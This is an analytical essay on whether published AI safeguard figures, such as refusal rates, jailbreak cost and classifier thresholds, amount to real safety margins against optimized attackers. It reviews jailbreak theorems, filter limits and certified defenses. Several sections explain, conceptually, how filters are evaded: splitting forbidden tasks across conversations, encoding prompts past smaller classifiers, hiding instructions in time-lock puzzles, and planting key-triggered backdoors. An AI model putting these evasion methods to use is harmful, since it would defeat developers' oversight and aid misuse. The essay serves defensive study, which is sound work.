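# Do Safety Margins in AI Safeguards Hold Against Optimized Attack?

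## What a safety margin is and what plays that role in AI safeguards

A safety margin is the gap between what a system can withstand and what its builders expect it to face. Engineers have quantified that gap since the eighteenth century, usually as a factor of safety, which is the load at which a part fails divided by the load it should carry in use. The factor is commonly about 2 for each structural member of a building, 3.5 to 4 for pressure vessels, and 1.5 for aircraft. AI developers now publish figures that readers tend to treat as safety margins, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how many hours hired attackers needed to get past its protections, and how cautiously the company has set its filters. Engineering safety factors assume that nobody is choosing the load to make the part fail, and whether the AI figures are comparable depends on whether that assumption holds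 for them.

### Loads that vary and loads that someone chooses

A platform that collapses under three tonnes and carries one tonne on average has a safety factor of 3. To get a probability of collapse from that ratio, an engineer also needs to know how the loads vary. *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (Elishakoff, 2001), a report for NASA, works out the conversion for several patterns of load. If loads follow an exponential distribution, in which small loads are common and heavier ones are steadily rarer with no upper limit, a safety factor of s gives a 1 − e^(−s) chance that a given load stays below the breaking point. For s = 3 that is 95%, so about one load in twenty would make the platform collapse. If loads instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, a safety factor of only 1.3 gives a failure probability of about one in a billion.

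So the same ratio can be adequate or too low, depending on the loads. Engineers also rarely rely on it alone. According to Acar, Kale and Haftka, in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, the traditional factor of 1.5 alone corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and passenger aircraft builders add conservative choices at each stage of design.

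Now suppose an adversary who wants the platform to fall chooses the load. He succeeds every time if he can bring four tonnes, and never if he can bring only two. The 95% and the average load no longer matter, because the load is no longer drawn from the distribution. The outcome depends only on whether the adversary can bring more weight than the platform can hold.

The problem gets worse if strength varies from place to place, as it does in anything complicated. Suppose the platform has 1,000 planks and one is rotten. Someone who steps on a plank at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling through. An adversary who taps the planks one by one finds the rotten one after at most 1,000 taps and can then break it whenever he likes. The only margin of any kind against him is the tapping he has to do first.

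Risk analysts have had this argument over terrorism. Some, following practice at the US Department of Homeland Security, estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that those probabilities depend on what the attacker learns before acting. In their example, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at both. The conventional analysis predicts plan B and protects only that target. But suppose the attacker can learn in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance he learns that it won't, in which case he switches to A. Protecting only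 B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both targets saves 576,000. The conventional analysis therefore recommends the worse defense, even though its estimates of 30% and 60% are correct.

*Nature plays with dice*, an operations-research paper on the same contrast, finds more generally that the best policy against chance events concentrates resources on the priority sites where they have the most impact, while the best policy against a deliberate attacker spreads them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable site. Someone attacking a chatbot is well informed by default, since they can try a request, see whether it goes through, and try another.

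A safety margin can still be useful without a probability attached. Engineers have never used safety factors solely as a substitute for probabilities. One textbook that Elishakoff quotes suggests "factor of ignorance" as a better name, and Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that safety factors are indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Defenders can also deter people, though not weather, because an attacker may decide that the attack isn't worth it. Brown and Cox note that deterrence matters in security but plays no part in the risk analysis of safety systems.

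### The layers, and what it means to break them

Developers protect a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the company's machines and that users access over the internet, with several layers of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that could help someone do serious harm. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen its inputs and outputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a hypothetical developer in which one classifier reads each request and rejects harmful ones, another reviews the request together with the answer, and both log what they block.

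The next safeguard is account monitoring. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Access limits help enforce the ban, because someone who had to prove his identity to open one account will struggle to open a second. The hypothetical developer also pays for reports of vulnerabilities and updates its models every 24 hours to fix them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists similar safeguards for Claude Fable 5: classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Many of these safeguards depend on the developer hosting the model. Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download, can switch off the outer layers.

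Layers help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. In aircraft, failures are partly independent because weak metal ends up where the stress calculation was wrong only by chance. An attacker deliberately looks for places where the layers' weaknesses coincide, so the chance of a breach is not simply the product of the layers' failure rates.

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to do something its safeguards exist to stop. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly as an automatic or trivially easy way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as it would with no restrictions. Universal jailbreaks worry people more because a serious misuse project involves many questions, and a jailbreak that works on only one of them doesn't help the attacker with the next.

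Jailbreaks also differ in what the attacker gains. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that first considers how far the output takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. If it takes him no further, the jailbreak gets the lowest grade and no further scoring. In one of the company's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a similar rating system.

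Testers mostly report two percentages. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. A model can have both a high refusal rate and a high ASR, because it might refuse 99% of plainly worded harmful requests and still answer most of them when someone uses a jailbreak.

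How the testers chose their attacks matters just as much. A static test uses a fixed list of prompts or attacks, chosen without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned to find weak points in the particular defense being tested.

### Rate, cost and threshold

A rate margin is safety inferred from a low attack success rate on a fixed test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has current examples. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons measure the "chance of a break within one attempt". Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological one in a report dated 18 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test in a report dated one day earlier.

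That fourfold gap is useful for comparing the two models, but the 1.4% works as a margin only if attackers behave like the test, trying the kind of attack in the benchmark once and then stopping. Gray Swan's attacks are realistic because they come from public competitions to break models, but nothing in the tracker's description suggests that it tunes them to each new release. The tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A rate margin holds up better when failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker. If twenty blocked requests lead to a ban and new accounts are hard to get, a low success rate per attempt limits the attacker's chance of succeeding.

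A cost margin measures safety by the attempts, hours or dollars an attacker needs to succeed. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. A cost margin is at least the right kind of quantity, because it compares the strength of the defense with the adversary's means, and that comparison still applies when an adversary chooses the load.

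Whether the effort needed to jailbreak a model protects anyone depends on who must make that effort and what they gain from it. Clymer and colleagues work through an example in which a developer's red team, people who attack the system with permission, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer plots the answers obtained against the hours spent, then compares those hours with how long would-be attackers are willing to persist. In the simplest case, jailbreaking the model takes more time than its help would save, so the attacker is better off without it.

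For the red team's hours to put a ceiling on the risk, a good deal has to be true at once:

- The test requests must resemble what real attackers need.
- The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the ones in deployment.
- The red-teamers must be more competent on average than the attackers they stand in for, with comparable resources and a real incentive to succeed.
- The model must behave in the test as it does in deployment.
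- The developer must spot new attacks and respond before the risk passes its limit (the authors use one month as a placeholder).

The attackers in this argument are novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer could satisfy every item on the list and still not know how well its safeguards would work against a state.

A cost margin can also fail through sharing. If the first person to find a universal jailbreak posts it online, everyone else can copy it without repeating the work of finding it. That is presumably why the hypothetical developer in the safety case buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever they get cheap enough for a novice.

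*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious about converting effort into risk. It states that red teaming can quantify how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. To compensate for the much greater effort a bad actor might put in, it suggests giving the red team full knowledge of the defenses or loosening the filters the team has to beat. Loosening the filters is the closest equivalent in this field to deliberately overloading a test beam.

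A threshold margin comes from the classifier's settings. In effect, a safety classifier scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer picks the score above which it blocks. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones from ordinary users, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" in this sense.

Of the three, this looks most like the engineer's factor, since there is an actual distance between the cut-off and the scores of the requests the developer fears. The developer assumes that an attacker who disguises a dangerous request will lower its score, but not by enough to get it through. That works if disguises move the score in small steps. If the attacker finds wording that the classifier misreads altogether, the score lands near zero and almost any cut-off would miss the request. The UK AI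 Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by a government body, says that a monitoring model weaker than the assistant it guards may not understand an exchange that the assistant does, which is a general reason to expect such cases.

### Breakable, and harder to break

Pessimists about these numbers argue that a capable attacker with time and feedback will drive every such margin toward zero, so the published figure describes only attackers who made little effort. They have strong evidence. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Anthropic itself considers it "probably impossible"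 to make any model fully robust.

Optimists claim that stronger safeguards make attacks take enough extra effort to matter, and part of the evidence comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In one test, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that got a system to answer questions about biological misuse. In another test six months later, on a different system, possibly from a different company, getting the same result took over seven hours and required a new technique.

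 The attacks performed about equally well once found. The second simply took about forty times as much expert effort.

The claims that every system can be broken and that breaking one now costs far more are compatible. The first means that at least one weakness exists, while the second is about how many attempts an attacker needs to find it. Developers can make weaknesses rarer for years without eliminating the last one. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol held in FAR.AI's priced test, but AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack help out of it. The test result applies only to the methods and budget used in that test.

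The disagreement is over how much protection the extra time provides. Going from ten minutes to seven hours is a fortyfold increase, but seven hours is only one working day. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and a person prepared to do that is unlikely to stop because it takes one more day. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did, which is plausible but not a measured result. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether each attacker has to repeat the search or can copy somebody else's result, and on whether automated search greatly reduces the work involved.

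Even the Institute makes only a modest case for strong safeguards. The cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling, so protecting today's best models cannot keep that capability from malicious actors permanently. It can, however, widen the "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders seeing a dangerous capability coming and malicious actors being able to use it.

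## Theorems on whether training can remove a harmful behavior

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, but this doesn't prove that the next system will break. Since 2023, several groups of theorists have looked for a proof. Some ask whether refusal training can remove a harmful behavior or only make it rarer. Others ask whether a filter could catch whatever training leaves behind. Most of the results are discouraging for developers, but the results depend on assumptions that fit some real systems much better than others.

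### How a prompt undoes a small probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved generator starts with a small weight, α, so without an unusual prompt, almost all of the model's text comes from the well-behaved one. Safety training works by reducing α.

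A prompt changes the weights. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and that text is evidence about which generator produced it. If the prompt contains sentences that the bad generator would write often and the good one hardly ever, the odds move toward the bad one by Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad generator = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Here P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and the good generator would write the prompt. Wolf and colleagues assume that the generators never become alike, so each further sentence drawn from the bad one adds, on average, at least β nats of evidence that it wrote the prompt. One nat multiplies those odds by about 2.7, and half a nat by about 1.65.

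Suppose α is 10⁻⁶ and each sentence adds half a nat to the log-odds. The odds start at one in a million and become even after about 28 sentences, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8 and 13.8/0.5 is 27.6. If the developer cuts α by another factor of a million, to 10⁻¹², the attacker needs about 55 sentences. Each thousandfold cut in α adds about 14 sentences, so the length of the prompt the attacker needs grows only linearly as α falls exponentially.

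The theorem requires slightly more than even odds. It guarantees that some prompt of length (1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) brings the model's average behavior score, on a scale from −1 to +1, to at most ε above the bad generator's level. With ε at 0.01, the two cases in the example need about 40 and 67 sentences.

To see whether real models resemble this picture, Wolf and colleagues took Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeableness, which served as the bad generator. Across the traits they tried, they estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and α at roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹³. Real sentences therefore carried far more evidence than the half nat in the example, and the ordinary chat model turned disagreeable after about three of them. However, disagreeableness is an attitude that a few sentences are enough to display, and the experiment did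 not test whether a few sentences would also overcome a model's refusal to help with weapons.

Wolf and colleagues also found that the version of the model without safety training had a β about five times smaller. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior. In the formula, a fivefold rise in β cancels a cut in α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. The evidence for the conjecture is thin, since it comes from two personality traits in one family of models.

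The theorem also extends to some common defenses. If the developer puts a fixed text in front of every conversation to encourage good behavior, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of that text. If the system draws n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only ln(n)/β more sentences, which is 14 in the half-nat example for n = 1,000. Long conversations help the defender somewhat more, because each refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for the good generator.

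The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, which is roughly what developers aim for when they filter dangerous material out of the training data. Limiting prompt length could also block the prompt used in the proof. At half a nat per sentence, a cap of 100 sentences would do this if α were below about 2 × 10⁻²². But the theorem gives only upper bounds on the length an attack needs, and a shorter prompt of some other kind may work, so the cap does not guarantee safety.

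### When training leaves the harmful answers in place

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a geometric argument. They split a prompt into a concept, which is what the request is about, and a query, which is how the user phrases it. The attacker may change the phrasing but not the concept. For a harmful concept, the model spreads its probability over many possible answers, some harmful and some safe. The model counts as jailbroken once the total probability of the harmful answers reaches some small threshold p, since an attacker who keeps asking can then expect to get one within about 1/p tries.

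The argument depends on safety training making harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. Su and colleagues attribute this to the standard training objective, which penalizes a model for moving far from its version before safety training. Developers include the penalty to keep the model useful, but it also keeps harmful answers possible because the earlier version could give them.

Now list all n possible answers. The model's behavior on one request is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, where each coordinate is the probability of an answer. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can push this point toward the harmful region by up to a distance ε. In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a region lies close to its boundary, so even a small push carries most safe points across. Their bound on the attacker's chance of success is

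1 − γₛ(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and a grows with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γₛ measures how densely training has packed models into the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach, compared with scattering them evenly.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much γₛ matters. With about 10,000 possible answers, ε = 0.03 and a = 0, the bracket is about 0.00135. If training scattered models evenly, γₛ would be 1 and the attacker would succeed at least 99.8% of the time. If training packed them about 740 times as densely into the deeply safe part, the bound would fall to zero and the theorem would no longer guarantee the attacker any success. Safety training is meant to pack them there. Su and colleagues state the condition that training has not concentrated the model in an "extremely safe area", but their theorem's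 title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", leaves it out.

They also used the analysis to change the training. For harmful requests, their version measures the model's drift from the earlier model's answers to a safely worded form of the request. Averaged over eleven ways of asking, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one standard set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, with a small loss of helpfulness compared with ordinary safety training. The change reduced the harmful behavior but came nowhere near removing it.

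*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (May 2026) proves a theorem that does not involve probabilities. The theorem concerns a model that should match one function on harmful inputs and a different function on harmless inputs. If the model's own function is analytic, meaning so smooth that its values on any small patch determine its values everywhere in a connected region, then matching the first function exactly on a patch of harmful inputs makes the model match it on the harmless ones too, so no setting of the parameters can satisfy both requirements.

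The theorem rules out a perfect boundary between refusing and helping, but it puts no lower limit on how often an imperfect one fails, because a smooth function can come as close to a sharp switch as anyone likes. For example, the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) is analytic, yet it is within 0.00005 of 0 at x = −0.1 and within 0.00005 of 1 at x = 0.1.

### Judging text by its meaning

If training doesn't fully remove a harmful behavior, the developer can put filters around the model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a filter that judges text by its meaning has limits that better machine learning won't remove.

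The theorems start from the problem of blocking malicious programs that models write. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, states that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, any nontrivial question about what the program does. A perfect malware checker would make it possible to determine whether any given program ever finishes, which has been proved impossible. If a malicious step is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program does damage exactly when the original finishes, so the checker's answer would also settle whether the original finishes.

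Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, or to models with limits on input and output. Rice's theorem also rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so a filter can still block every program it can't verify. Such a filter would over-refuse, and it amounts to a threshold margin pushed to its extreme.

Their second result does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible rewriting the user requests, such as encryption, and that the user can reverse it. A forbidden answer is then just as harmful in its rewritten form. Any innocent-looking text could be a forbidden text rewritten this way, so a filter that sees only the output has to allow everything or block everything. A filter that also sees the request, like the second classifier in Clymer and colleagues' design,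 has an advantage, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

The argument that probably matters most in practice is that many forbidden things consist of permitted parts. Ransomware is a set of functions that each have ordinary uses, so a user who requests them in separate conversations never makes a forbidden request and has nothing to disguise. A filter that checks one conversation at a time has no basis for blocking any of them. Glukhov and colleagues describe a worst case in which a filter that permits even two different outputs can leak any text, because the user can extract it as a series of yes-or-no answers. This would be slow, since a text of 2,000 characters at eight bits per character takes 16,000 conversations, and account monitoring ought to detect that many.

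Splitting a task also requires the user to know how the parts fit together. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case mostly lack that knowledge, but a skilled attacker may have it and want the model only for the labor. Filters that check one exchange at a time therefore protect better against novices than against skilled attackers. Even this isn't certain, because novices may be able to get the overall plan from the model too.

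### Filters that run faster than the model

Developers usually make filters much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter adds cost and delay to every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove a limit for such filters in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They give Llama Guard 4 as an example, which has around 12 billion parameters and is far smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini.

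The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation that adding more machines can't speed up. In the classic version the solver has to square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can jump straight to the end. The argument then goes as follows:

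1. A program that writes ordinary-looking prompts makes random choices as it goes, so it consumes a stream of random bits.
2. The attacker seals a forbidden instruction in a puzzle whose bits look random, and feeds those bits to the program in place of the random ones.
3. The prompt that comes out looks like any other innocent prompt.
4. The model works backward from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
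5. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the bits from random ones, or the prompt from an innocent one.

The fourth step needs a model with a special mode for recovering and solving hidden puzzles. The theorem shows that such models exist, not that any deployed model is one. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived flaws have a history of becoming real problems. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

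The 2026 version adds a better reply. A filter that an outside body such as a regulator imposes without access to the model's internals ought to work on every model, and a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. This is a fair point, but a developer guarding its own model needs a filter that works only on that model. Some ordinary models partly resemble the one constructed in the proof, because they can decode text that a small filter can't. When Ball and colleagues applied simple encodings to 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, the share that passed one 8-billion-parameter filter rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%.

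The theorem on output filters drops the requirement that the filter be weaker than the model. But its proof constructs the standard of harm as well as the model, and that standard may take far more time to compute than either the model or the filter has. The paper notes that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A chemist can recognize instructions for a nerve agent, but nobody can quickly tell whether a long business plan will hurt people in five years. The theorem is therefore less relevant to misuse than to advice whose harm appears late.

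The earlier version also includes a variant in which the model and the attacker share a secret key. In that case, no filter with a realistic amount of computing power can detect the harmful prompts, however much more powerful it is than the model. Because someone must have rigged the model in advance, the result applies to sabotage during development rather than to jailbreaks by ordinary users.

The theorem about input filters supports only the claim that a filter much faster than the model it guards cannot protect every possible model. It does not cover filters that have as much computing power as the model or that read the model's internal activity. This is narrower than the popular reading of this kind of work, given in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). Ball and colleagues conclude from the theorem that government auditors should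 have access to models' weights.

### An input that exists and an input someone can find

Most of these theorems prove that a breaking input exists, but not how many attempts an attacker needs to find it. For example, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that a system with any adversarial prompts has infinitely many, because anyone can add harmless padding to the longest prompt on a supposedly complete list and get one that isn't on it. But a filter that recognized the original prompt under the padding would also block the padded versions, and the number of adversarial prompts has no bearing on how long an attacker takes to find the first one.

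Wolf and colleagues prove more than that a breaking prompt exists. They build one by sampling sentences from the bad generator, and an appendix proves that most samples work once they are long enough. With the values they measured on Llama 2, about six sentences would give the attacker a 90% chance of success. An attacker who has the bad generator can therefore find a breaking prompt easily. Nobody can extract the bad generator from a real model, so the team fine-tuned a misbehaving copy as a substitute. An attacker with an open-weight model can do the same. Someone attacking a hosted model can't freely fine-tune a copy of it, so they have to find a jailbreak on a different model and hope it transfers to the hosted one.

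Ball and colleagues also show that, in the model used for their proof, making a poisoned prompt takes about as long as making an innocent one. Su and colleagues suggest that a larger computing budget corresponds to a larger ε, but they give no formula for converting dollars into ε. None of the theorems gives the number of hours or dollars needed to attack a deployed chatbot, so they don't rule out a cost margin. They cast more doubt on a rate margin. If Wolf and colleagues' picture is even roughly right, a model with a refusal rate of 99.9999% on ordinary requests could still misbehave almost every time when given a particular prompt of a few dozen sentences.

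The theorems also leave out the consequences of failed attempts. In the proofs, an attacker can send any number of prompts of any length without losing his account. Glukhov and colleagues take this into account and recommend that developers treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of looking for a classifier good enough to solve it.

### Guarantees for the defender

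Some theorems favor the defense. The strongest kind is a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the outcome. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses random deletion, which has a counterpart in image classification. The system makes many copies of a request, deletes a random part of each, and combines the results.

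As a simplified example, suppose a harmful request has 100 words, each copy keeps ten of them at random, and the attacker may replace five words. About 58% of the copies will contain none of the replaced words, so the attacker can't affect them. If more than 92% of the copies led to a refusal before the change, a majority still will afterward, whatever the new words are. If the attacker may replace seven words, fewer than half of the copies are unaffected, and the guarantee no longer holds.

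Cheng and colleagues report that on Llama-3, another of Meta's models, the success rate of automated attacks that optimize a string of text fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. Those are impressive figures for that type of attack. However, the certificate covers changes to only a handful of words, so it doesn't apply when an attacker rewrites the whole request.

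Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, the first certificate for jailbreaks, also runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt, and its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack probably fails, which is closer to how such attacks behave. These assumptions fit strings of gibberish tuned character by character, but not persuasive paragraphs in plain English, which still work with typos.

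In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) study attacks that append an optimized string to a harmful request. They consider adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model to refuse such attacks, and argue that training on strings of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against strings of length M. If an attacker quadruples the length of the string, the developer only has to double the length of the training strings. For this class of attacks, the scaling favors the defender, unlike in the mixture argument.

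The proof covers a simplified, one-layer version of a language model on a simple prediction task. In experiments on five open-weight models, training on appended strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) cut the success of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%. Many attacks must still have succeeded. The result also doesn't cover attacks that don't use appended strings.

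*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) avoids assumptions about the attack by using several models. The system picks one of k models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give to that answer, divided by the average over all k. If it accepts nothing after a fixed number of rounds, it declines to answer.

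Suppose there are five models and s is 3. A jailbreak makes one model give a harmful answer half the time, while each of the other four would give it one time in a million. In each round, the system proposes that answer about one time in ten and accepts it when proposed with probability 1 in 100,000. The answer therefore gets out about once in a million rounds, so the compromised model adds almost nothing to the risk.

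The guarantee is relative to the safest s models, so it is weak if those models are unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up that tries to identify which models are unsafe for a given task as the system runs, describes the method as needing more safe models than unsafe ones. A jailbreak that works on three of the five models at once violates the theorem's conditions. Such jailbreaks are more likely if the models share weaknesses, and models trained on similar text with similar methods may well do so.

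## Ten years of image-classifier robustness as a base rate

The theorems don't show how well defenses hold up in practice against skilled attackers. The longest record comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. In 2013 researchers showed that deliberately chosen changes to a picture, too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier mislabel it. They called such a picture an adversarial example. Researchers have since published hundreds of defended classifiers, and others have attacked many of them under fixed rules with public scores. That history gives a base rate, which is how often claims of robustness held up when someone tried hard to refute them.

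### The rules of the contest

The standard benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its learned parameters, and may change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the classifier still labels correctly under this attack.

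An attacker who knows the parameters can calculate whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the classifier's error. The attacker moves every value a little in the harmful direction, pulls back any that have gone past the limit of 8, and repeats. This works almost perfectly against a classifier with no defense. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to such attacks, lists an undefended classifier that labels 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

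The defense that has lasted best is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered pictures. As a formula, the developer looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255

Here x is a picture with color values scaled from 0 to 1, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, L measures the error of the classifier f_θ, and E is the average over pictures. The attacker's inner problem is to find the most damaging change, and the developer's outer problem is to choose parameters θ that keep the damage low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers approximate it with a short attack, usually of ten steps. Each round of training then takes about nine times as much computation as usual, and training against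 a weak attack produces a classifier that resists only weak attacks.

Testers use a standard suite called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two of them follow the classifier's error uphill as described above, using different measures of error. A third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, so it doesn't need the parameters. A picture counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack runs a new search on every picture, but it uses the same methods whatever the defense, which makes it a very strong static test.

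### From 44% to 74%

The record on RobustBench starts with the adversarial training that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017. These are the best entries from selected years since then:

| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 7.7 |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 1.7 |
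| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.6 |

The total gain is 29.67 points in seven years, or about 4.2 points a year, but more than two thirds of it came by 2020. Nothing has beaten the 2024 entry, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks first. Averaged over the nine years to 2026, the gain falls to 3.3 points a year. Researchers are still making smaller advances in training methods that use less compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reported 50.45% for a small network trained by a fast method, 0.46 points above the best fast method published before it.

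Under attack, the best classifier in 2017 got 56 images in 100 wrong. The best one now gets 26 wrong, including about six it would get wrong without an attack. That is real progress, and it took a lot of computing. The record-setting classifier in 2023 was trained on 50 million synthetic images, and the one in 2024 on 300 million. But a safeguard that fails on a quarter of attempts is still too unreliable to depend on.

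Defended classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, much as stricter filters refuse more harmless requests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with the best undefended one, which gets 99.5% of ordinary pictures right. The defended ones were 12 percentage points less accurate on average, and the ten most robust were still nearly six points less accurate. Part of the average gap comes from older network designs. It was 7.6 points when the defended classifiers were compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

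RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated by any method. For nearly all entries, this is within a tenth of a percentage point of the AutoAttack figure. The large exceptions are mostly classifiers with an unusual component added. One such component is MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Adding it to the record classifier raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, an apparent new record. An attack that took MeanSparse into account lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the classifier without it. In July 2026, Bunzel still gave 75.28% as the best result.

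The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, the hundred-category version of the contest. RobustBench shows MeanSparse falling from 44.78% to 42.25%, while a newer attack lowered the adversarially trained leader only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

### The collapses of 2018 and 2020

MeanSparse lost two points, whereas many earlier defenses lost nearly all of theirs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier but offered no proof. Seven worked by disrupting the gradients that attackers follow, for example by adding randomness or a step that can't be differentiated. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual search no longer found them.

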